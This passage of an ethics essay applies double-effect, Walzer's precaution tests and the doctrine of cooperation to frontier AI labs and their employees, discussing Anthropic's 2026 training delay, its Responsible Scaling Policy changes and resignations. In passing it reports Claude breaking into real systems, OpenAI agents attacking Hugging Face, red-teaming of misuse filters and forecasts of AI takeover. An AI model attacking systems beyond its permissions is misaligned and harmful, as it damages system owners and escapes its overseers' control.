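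### Political options in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms more critically, as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits would make a slowdown easier to verify, but they do not themselves cause one. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

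Bills before Congress go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

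The British proposal is broader but less specific. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose agreement Lifland's group thinks is necessary. But the announcement does not list a limit on the speed of AI development among the compact's subjects.

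These plans face large obstacles. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI in July, and policymakers feared that if the US slowed down alone, China would take the lead. There is also little time if the most worried experts are right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause and expects very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. On that timetable, a law that takes 18 months to come into force would be too late.

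But governments can act quickly when they want to. Parekh notes that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. These measures controlled access to finished models, but a slowdown would also have to cover training and research inside the companies.

No lab can bring about a worldwide slowdown by itself, so under Lazar's test a slowdown is not yet an alternative that could make building unnecessary. Each lab still decides how hard to work for one, and whether to build in the meantime. Such work was more likely to succeed in December 2026 than a year earlier, because rivals had publicly accepted the idea of a slowdown and legislators had drafted some of the powers it would need.

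### Why a lab must judge necessity again

A defender who may shoot an armed attacker must stop if the attacker drops her weapon. A lab's options also change, and it makes a new decision each time it trains or releases a model, so an argument that was sound when the lab was founded may no longer hold.

Amodei gives an example of such a change. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, so researchers could make good use of extra time. By his account, slowing down has become a much better option in three years. Better access for outside evaluators would strengthen the case for research without building, and an enforceable agreement would remove the main reason to race. But a careful lab would have fewer good alternatives to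 building if a reckless developer pulled far ahead or governments abandoned their plans.

A lab that has grown rich at the frontier may be slow to notice when its reasons for being there no longer hold. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would, given the commercial and institutional momentum against leaving. Zarkesh describes a change in the opposite direction, from staying near the frontier to pushing it forward.

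## What a lab must give up to reduce the harm it foresees

Even a lab with no better alternative to building has to decide how much money and speed to give up to make its models safer. Mangan's four conditions do not settle this. A bomber pilot attacking a valuable target could satisfy all four and still fly high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though this makes his bombs more likely to hit houses.

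### Walzer's revision

Michael Walzer thought the traditional doctrine required too little of soldiers, because it is easy not to want civilians dead. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he added a second intention besides hitting the target: the soldier must also try to reduce the harm he foresees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means being willing to accept more risk or give up some of the benefit.

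One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards and his comrades were clearing a French village by throwing grenades into cellars, and the safest method was to throw first and look afterwards. But villagers were sheltering in some of the cellars, so the soldiers shouted down before they threw, even though any Germans down there could have come up firing. At one cellar, Richards and another man had shouted twice and were about to pull the pins when a young woman answered.

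Walzer also describes Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from a very low altitude to be more accurate, at greater risk to themselves. In Norway, the Allies wanted to destroy a plant at Vemork that made heavy water, which they feared Germany would use to build an atomic bomb. They sent commandos instead of bombers to spare the people living nearby, even though an earlier party had died in the attempt. The commandos succeeded, but the Germans repaired the plant, and American bombers later attacked it and killed about twenty civilians.

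Governments wrote similar duties into Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, also in 1977. An attacker must take precautions and give warning, as customary law also requires, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive. Walzer asks for more, since the article does not expressly require soldiers to risk their lives for civilians.

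Together, Walzer's revision and the rules of war suggest three tests for a lab:

1. **Precaution:** it takes precautions that cost it money or position.
2. **Warning:** it plainly warns the people it endangers.
3. **Stopping:** it stops when its precautions fail.

The precaution test includes what a lab gives up because a lab would take some precautions out of self-interest. For example, guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against thieves also protects the lab's most valuable property. But a sacrifice is only evidence of good faith and doesn't by itself protect anyone, as when a soldier takes a useless risk.

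### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to make later ones more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

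In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay. He promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The training delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland reports the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost. The 14-day wait would add more time if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. In the model, this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of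 nearly all white-collar work by about four. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

These estimates only address when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and good security work could prevent a theft even if it didn't delay those capabilities. So the value of the delay depends on how the company uses the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that this would be an egregious deception and that someone would expose it. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company could check whether this happened.

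### Calvin's complaints and Amodei's reply

In October, Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety legislation, had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz lists his nine complaints. Four concerned its efforts to build faster:

- an in-house team designing chips
- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- heavy spending of its own computing power on speeding up AI research
- Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks

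Two more were about changes to its safety policies. The others were a letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft federal bill.

Amodei answered by listing choices that he said had cost Anthropic money while making AI safer. The company had supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put very strict biological filters on its models, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Department of War, supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also published long safety reports and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

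Amodei said the four complaints on Calvin's list about building faster concerned ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices had serious drawbacks, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make them in several cases.

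Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives things up for safety. The biological filters are the best example, because they reduce a harm that the company's own models could cause, and Amodei says it has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Giving away stock is generous, but it doesn't make a model safer. A sacrifice that reduces one danger also doesn't free a lab from its duty to reduce others. Richards still had to shout into the second cellar after shouting into the first, and a lab that turns down Chinese customers still has to take care when it uses Claude to speed up AI research.

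### What counts as a warning

An army can drop leaflets telling people to leave a district before an attack, but nobody can escape a catastrophe that kills everyone. A lab's warning is therefore useful mainly to people who can demand or provide protection, such as voters and legislators. They need to know how large the lab thinks the danger is and what has already gone wrong.

Anthropic has been fairly frank in writing about AI's risks. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as serious risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, but claims only that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", a kind of statement few companies publish about their own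 products.

The company has been less frank with larger audiences. In the television interview that Soares criticises, Amodei came closest to answering the question about human extinction when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". A viewer who heard only that answer would not have known that he had once put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

Anthropic's letter to Congress is a more serious lapse, because legislators are best able to act on a warning. In it, Anthropic described the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The configuration error was real, but Claude also attacked the systems. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, which counts in its favour by the warning test, though an accurate letter would have done more good.

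### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced beyond its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving level 4 and above for later.

| Version | Date | Main change |
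|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | It allowed itself more flexibility in assessing risks, but kept the promise to pause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | It added thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | It narrowed the protection that level 3 required against theft by insiders, shortly before it first applied that level |
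| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause alone, and added public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 and later | From 2 April 2026 | It revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for asking other companies to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

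The change also moved the company's focus from gross risk to net risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that earlier versions committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. The new version addresses the combined risk from all developers, because if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies might set the pace. The new policy therefore lets Anthropic create more risk itself if it believes the total will be lower.

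Walzer's revision fits the old policy better. Richards had to avoid killing the people in the cellar himself, and a more careless platoon coming up the road would not have excused him from shouting first. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a careless platoon would have killed the same woman, whereas pausing might leave everyone in greater danger. That objection is fair if the lab's estimate of its rivals is right, but the old policy protected people in case the estimate was wrong.

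Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy before the problem it described had arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

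Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run because its safeguards were not good enough, which is nearly what the abandoned promise would have required. The delay therefore counts in the company's favour under the stopping test. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a promise, because the company can decide differently next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

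The new safety goals are not binding either, though Anthropic has met at least one of them. That goal was to build an internal method that found ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

### When safety pays

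Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Investors may have had other reasons to buy that Monday, but the rise suggests they did not expect the delay to do much damage.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* objects to this combination of safety and salesmanship. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the campaign and published the statement on 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened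 its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it.

Jeff McMahan, whose criticisms of double effect appear above, signed the statement, as did the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. So did Guillaume Verdon, who has argued for faster AI progress under the name Beff Jezos. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. It is also unfair to say that the company made the largest change to its policy "quietly", since it explained that change in a long public post.

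The accusation about branding is stronger, but a precaution can be worthwhile even if the lab profits from it. If customers prefer a careful lab, being careful costs it little money, and Amodei's race to the top depends on that. But profitable precautions are weak evidence of how a lab will behave when safety is expensive. Postponing the share offering would have been a more demanding test. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks of AI but not concerned enough to postpone it.

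### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also earns some credit under the stopping test. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI acted after an accident rather than before one, but the test requires a lab to stop after a failure, and OpenAI did.

OpenAI has a weaker record on precautions that require sacrifice. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible the following May. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power. In 2025, OpenAI also became the first of the two companies to make its promises depend on what competitors do.

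Google has sometimes been slow to tell the public about its safety tests. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model about three weeks before publishing the accompanying safety document. After Anthropic's policy change, Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic's later delay is evidence that a company can slow down alone by at least a few weeks.

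Anthropic has probably done better than both companies on precaution and warning, though the comparison is closer on stopping because OpenAI paused. But Walzer compares what a soldier did with what the soldier could have done, so being more careful than one's rivals is not enough.

### How much a lab has to sacrifice

Walzer asked soldiers to accept risk only up to roughly the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation, or cause losses so heavy that they could not repeat it. A lab can similarly argue that it need not take a precaution that would make it lose all its influence, because it could then no longer make AI safer, which was its reason for building AI.

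The invented numbers in the earlier example show how far short of that limit a useful precaution might fall. The lab has a 30% chance of building the decisive system, its own system carries a 15% risk, and the total risk is 19.2%. Suppose longer testing would cut the risk from the lab's system to 12% but slow the lab down, lowering its chance of building the decisive system to 25%. The total risk would then fall to 18.75%. Testing would reduce the total risk as long as the lab's chance stayed above 20%, so the lab should be willing to lose up to a third of its original chance.

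Suppose that the lab's system carries an 18% risk, and that the only precaution that could reduce it would put the lab out of the race. Walzer's limit doesn't require the lab to take the precaution and carry on, since that is impossible, but the lab must still count the danger that remains. Without the precaution, the total risk is 20.1% if the lab builds and 20% if it abstains, so it should not build. Similarly, if commandos could reach a target only by killing everyone in a nearby town, that would be a reason to call off the mission.

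The same reasoning applies to the security standards that Anthropic says it cannot meet alone. Nobody can blame a company for failing to do the impossible, but it can still decide not to train a model that would need that protection, or wait until governments can help provide it. If its leaders conclude that building the model is still better, they have to defend the full risk from an inadequately protected model.

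A lab can also misuse the argument that it needs to keep its influence, because almost every precaution reduces that influence. Its leaders could reject each precaution by saying they need their position for more important decisions later, and never judge a decision important enough to justify losing influence. One remedy is to promise in advance what the lab will give up and when, as Anthropic did in 2023. Under a narrower version in its current policy, Anthropic aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This protects Anthropic's position but leaves the public relying on its judgment whenever a rival refuses to follow them.

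Anthropic is a long way from Walzer's limit. A company that has just raised $81 billion could give up more than six weeks and wait longer than 14 days. Amodei points out that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop for a year without an agreement, but a much weaker reason not to extend the delay in January if the security work is unfinished. He has said the company would extend it in that case.

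## Employees and supporters of a lab

Dario Amodei and a few colleagues will decide whether to extend Anthropic's training delay in January. Most of the people who build, fund or use the company's models will have no say. Anyone who joins or supports a lab contributes to a plan that others direct. Catholic moralists have a separate doctrine for people in that position, called cooperation with wrongdoing. Oderberg (2017), in *Further clarity on co-operation and morality*, treats it as an instance of double-effect reasoning. The helper's act has a good effect, such as a wage or a safer model, and the foreseen bad effect of helping somebody else do wrong.

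If a lab isn't doing wrong, its staff need no excuse for helping it. But nobody has good evidence that a safety-focused lab lowers the risk of catastrophe, so a careful employee will want to know whether she could justifiably stay even if the lab is wrong to build dangerous AI.

### Formal and material cooperation

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 moral opinions as too lax. One concerned a servant who lets his master stand on his shoulders to climb through a window and rape a young woman. According to this opinion, the servant does not sin gravely if he helps because he fears serious harm, such as being turned out of the house. After that, Catholic moralists could hardly say that people may help with any wrongdoing to keep their jobs.

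The standard treatment of cooperation in wrongdoing comes from Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop. According to Flannery's *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (2021), Liguori used a distinction that theologians had developed in the century before the condemnation. Formal cooperation, which is always wrong, "concurs in the bad will of the other", as the Christian ethicist Albino Barrera quotes Liguori. In material cooperation, the helper concurs only in the bad act.

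Material cooperation is very common. *Bioethics in Brief* gives the examples of taxpayers whose money may fund unjust wars and a bus driver who can foresee that some passengers are on their way to do evil. Such cooperation is permissible if the helper has a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger when the help is closer to the wrong or when the wrongdoer needs the help more.

EWTN's *Co-operation In Evil* lists the traditional degrees of closeness in material cooperation, which is either immediate or mediate. Mediate cooperation is either proximate or remote. A man who helps carry a stolen safe out of a bank takes part in the theft itself, so his help is immediate. Lending the thieves a van is proximate help, and servicing the van beforehand is remote help. If only one locksmith in town can open the safe, he needs a stronger reason to help than one of fifty people who could have lent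 a van.

A person can cooperate formally without sharing the wrongdoer's ultimate aim. Watt, in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, points out that all our intentions count, including those about means. A helper who shares the intention that makes the act wrong is therefore a formal cooperator, however good her further purpose. Whether a lab's employees and supporters cooperate formally in wrongdoing depends on what makes building the AI wrong, if it is wrong. No employee wants a catastrophe. But if it is wrong in itself to build a system that nobody knows how to control, anyone whose purpose is to get such a system built shares the wrongful intention, even if she hopes it will behave well.

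*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* summarises a different, secular account of complicity by Lepora and Goodin. On this account, someone is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to something wrong and knows, or is to blame for not knowing, that she is doing so. Her degree of complicity depends on factors such as how central, close and reversible her contribution is, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. By this standard, nearly everyone who works at a lab that does wrong is complicit, though some are far more so than others.

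### Four roles

| Role | What the lab gains | Closeness to building | Does the person intend the lab to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Safer models, which may also be easier to sell | Close | Not necessarily |
| Capabilities engineer | More capable models | Immediate | Yes, as the purpose of the job |
| Investor | Money, if the shares are new | Proximate or remote | Sometimes |
| Customer | A little revenue | Remote | Rarely |

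The engineer is in the weakest position. She builds the model, and by Duff's failure test she intends it to become more capable, because she has failed at her job if it doesn't. If building it is wrong in itself, she is a formal cooperator and no good purpose excuses her. Her best defence is that the lab is right to build, so she needs more confidence in the lab's case than anyone else in the table.

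A safety researcher can do her job well while hoping that the lab will cancel its next model. If she tests models for dangerous behaviour, a cancelled release might even be her greatest success. Her help to the lab is then a side effect, though it may be a large one. Some safety work makes models more obedient and therefore easier to sell, and a release may depend on her team's approval. She can also see things the public can't. EWTN's page lists nine traditional ways of sharing in another person's guilt, including silence and defending the wrong afterwards. A researcher who found a serious danger and kept quiet about it would share in the wrong, whatever good her research did.

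Safety researchers at a lab are in some ways like people who run needle exchanges, who make drug use less harmful without approving of it. *An ethical defense of safer supply* reports an argument by Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino that running a needle exchange does not make people complicit in drug use, at least if wrongdoing depends on the resulting harm. The comparison helps safety researchers only if their work reduces harm. Even then, the cases differ because a lab endangers people who have not consented, whereas drug users mainly endanger themselves.

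Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's November offering gave the company money to spend on building, but someone who buys the same shares from another investor a month later gives it nothing directly. Church Life Journal's *How to Vaccinate Like a Catholic* calls it material cooperation to pay for someone's product without intending the evil they will do with the money, and formal cooperation to pay with that intention. An investor who only wants a return is therefore a material cooperator, but one who uses her votes to push the company to build faster intends the building itself.

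One customer's subscription makes almost no difference to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars, but customers together pay for much of what it builds. According to Dominic Farrell, Barrera objects that the traditional doctrine cannot account for how people become complicit in a harm that builds up through a market when each contributes only slightly. That objection seems right about AI. A customer who asks only how much her own payment matters will always conclude that it hardly matters. But she can also choose between labs, and paying the more careful one rewards its care, provided she has some evidence of which one that is.

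### George the chemist

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of a scrupulous person choosing whether to take harmful work. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has small children and is in poor health. He can't find a job, so his wife has to work, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along with greater zeal. He wants George partly because he worries about that zeal.

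A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would tell George to accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and objected above all that the utilitarian finds it obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Asking George to drop his deepest convictions because of what a rival would do treats him as a mere channel for producing good results, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

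George's case resembles a lab's own argument, in which a careful builder takes the place of a careless one, but it fits some employees better than others. George would do good at the laboratory by working slowly, which is not what his employer would be paying him for. His nearest counterpart is a capabilities engineer who joins a lab to slow its work, and she would have to deceive her employer every day. The case fits a safety researcher less well, because she does good by doing her job well.

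George also objects to the weapons themselves, while many people at AI companies want advanced AI eventually and object to the speed and the danger. Carlsmith, for instance, thinks humanity will need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential. Working on AI does not go against such a person's convictions the way weapons research goes against George's. But someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence and takes a job building it because others would do it worse is in much the same position as George.

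Defenders of joining a lab may say that if a job really would lower the chance of human extinction, refusing it to protect one's integrity looks self-indulgent. But the same reasoning would support taking any job, including the engineer's, as long as the person could persuade herself that she was slightly better than her replacement.

### The debate on deontological bars

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander describes a quarrel of this sort among people who worry about AI. Many of them think they should do whatever improves the world unless it breaks a hard rule, which they call a deontological bar, such as the ban on assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin may be wrong about the results. Even if he is right, far more people think they can foresee such results than can, so everyone does better if nobody tries.

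Some of these people want to help the least irresponsible labs win the race. Others want to pause or ban AI research, and suspect that a moral rule forbids supporting a company whose product has an 80% chance of causing disaster merely because a rival's has a 90% chance. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. Taking the job would have good consequences, but most people would want a rule against it.

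Some people who work with the labs are in turn suspicious of campaigners. They think a moral prohibition might rule out certain kinds of mass politics, which would involve alliances with figures such as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, slogans that the campaigners themselves find vapid, and protests that attract a few violent people.

Alexander looks for a general rule that would settle both cases. He first tries acting as if everyone would follow your example, but then Ukraine would have to abolish its army. He then tries "don't be the first to break a norm that generally works". Ukraine could keep its army under this rule, but a blogger could also spread misinformation, since other people already do. His third rule forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, unless following the norm means cooperating while your enemy takes advantage of you. He admits it is hard to say how much you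 must be losing before the exception applies.

He concludes that neither employees nor supporters of a lab violate a moral prohibition. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so any norm against supporting one has broken down. But he notices that the same reasoning would permit someone to work as a slightly less brutal guard, and he has no objection to that which wouldn't also count against Ukraine's army.

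The doctrine of cooperation offers an answer, because it starts from what the person does in the job. The guard beats prisoners himself, so he is brutal even if he is only 90% as brutal as his colleagues, and his replacement's behaviour doesn't change that. A doctor who went to the camp only to treat sick prisoners would be in a different position, even though she also worked for the camp and might keep prisoners fit for forced labour. A capabilities engineer is more like the guard if building dangerous AI is wrong in itself, while a safety researcher is more like the doctor. Ukraine's soldiers resist an aggressor, so they aren't cooperating with wrongdoing.

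A reply to Alexander, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that a bar can apply only to someone who believes the facts that make the act wrong. Two people can make the same false statement, but only the one who knows it is false is lying. Likewise, a person breaks a rule against helping to cause extinction only if she thinks the company she helps is fairly likely to cause it. If the bar depended on the truth rather than her beliefs, it would just be consequentialism presented as a deontological rule. The reply sensibly advises critics to tell an optimistic engineer that she is wrong about the danger before accusing her of breaking a rule.

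Without some qualification, though, this view implies that Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% and works on reducing it, is blameworthy, and that a colleague who has never thought about the risk is not. Lepora and Goodin's account avoids that result because it treats culpable ignorance as grounds for blame. An employee whose chief executive has warned of catastrophe can't easily claim that she wasn't warned.

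Critics and defenders of Anthropic have also argued online about whether building dangerous AI is like murder. Defenders say the two differ in an important way, because someone you decide not to murder lives, but if one lab decides not to build dangerous AI, another may build it anyway and kill everyone. Critics answer that if several people are plotting to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed than theirs.

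A more useful example from the same debate is a country in which two political parties both want to commit genocide. Defenders think a wiser person could justifiably found a third party that drew on the same voters, if this made genocide less likely. Critics say that if the new party then committed genocide, even an official who only did paperwork would share responsibility. Much depends on how the party wins votes, because if it had to promise genocide to compete, its founder would be promoting what he hoped to prevent. A lab that must keep building more capable models to stay influential has a similar problem.

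### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In a 2025 post explaining why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, Joe Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future. He wrote that the company itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

He thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident of it. He acknowledged an argument that the work would matter little because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, however good those instructions are. He answered that even an obedient model could cause a disaster if its instructions were badly chosen, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurred. He also expected to learn a lot from seeing how a frontier company works.

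Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but says that this is not a "decisive crux" for whether he should work there. He accepts that new employees should expect, as a first guess, to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, and so to do net harm if it does. But he thinks a person's particular work can outweigh this, after allowing for bias. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

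The first part of this argument is sound. A harmful organisation can employ someone who does more good than harm, as the camp doctor might. That doesn't settle whether she may work there, and on this question Carlsmith acknowledges that he relies on a fairly strong intuition about people he knows, including Hubinger. An intuition about people one likes is weak evidence. He has a better argument from the doctrine of cooperation, because safety staff can do their work without intending what makes the lab's act wrong. That argument is weaker for an engineer who makes models more capable. Carlsmith's own job falls between these two cases, because a well-designed character makes Claude both safer and more attractive to customers.

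Carlsmith took some precautions against the job's effect on him. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and said that losing the chance to write in public would be a strong reason to leave. He worried that his presence would lead people to trust the company too much, and published the post partly to show how limited his endorsement was. One commenter thought the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested he work for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently.

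### Coxon, Benton and Bengio on leaving

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at Anthropic, which put him in the engineer's role. When he announced his resignation, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Even so, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but expected it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify pressing on. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

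Two people who stayed, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees are more worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The three had similar fears, but Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, left, while Hubinger and Marks, who try to make them safer, stayed. The doctrine of cooperation would sort them in roughly the same way, though three cases are weak evidence.

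Joe Benton doesn't fit that pattern, because he left Anthropic's safety team. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. When he wrote it, he was about to join METR. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. His argument is mainly about where he can do the most good, and a colleague could accept it without thinking that safety work at Anthropic is wrong.

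On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio made a broader appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and focus on making their own work as safe as they can.

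Bengio writes from experience about self-deception. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Employees should take this seriously, since their salaries, shares and friendships depend on believing that their work is justified. Bengio has an interest too, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and says it needs people like these employees. LawZero has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Well-funded alternatives strengthen his case, because an employee who could do as much good without helping a lab build dangerous AI would fail the necessity condition by staying.

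Employees can also warn others by leaving. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI regulation, agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Few employees could expect such an audience, and resignations would attract less attention as more people resigned.

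### If someone else would take the job

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is partly an argument about blame. The article on safer supply describes the philosopher Gregory Mellema's view that people can be complicit in a harm by enabling it, which means contributing a key ingredient. If Red sells Pat a gun for a murder and Pat commits it, Red is complicit, even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. Likewise, an engineer who helps build a dangerous model is responsible for her contribution, even if twenty other applicants wanted her job. Under the doctrine of cooperation, being easy to replace makes no difference if her cooperation is formal. Otherwise, it means she needs a less serious reason for helping, but she still needs one.

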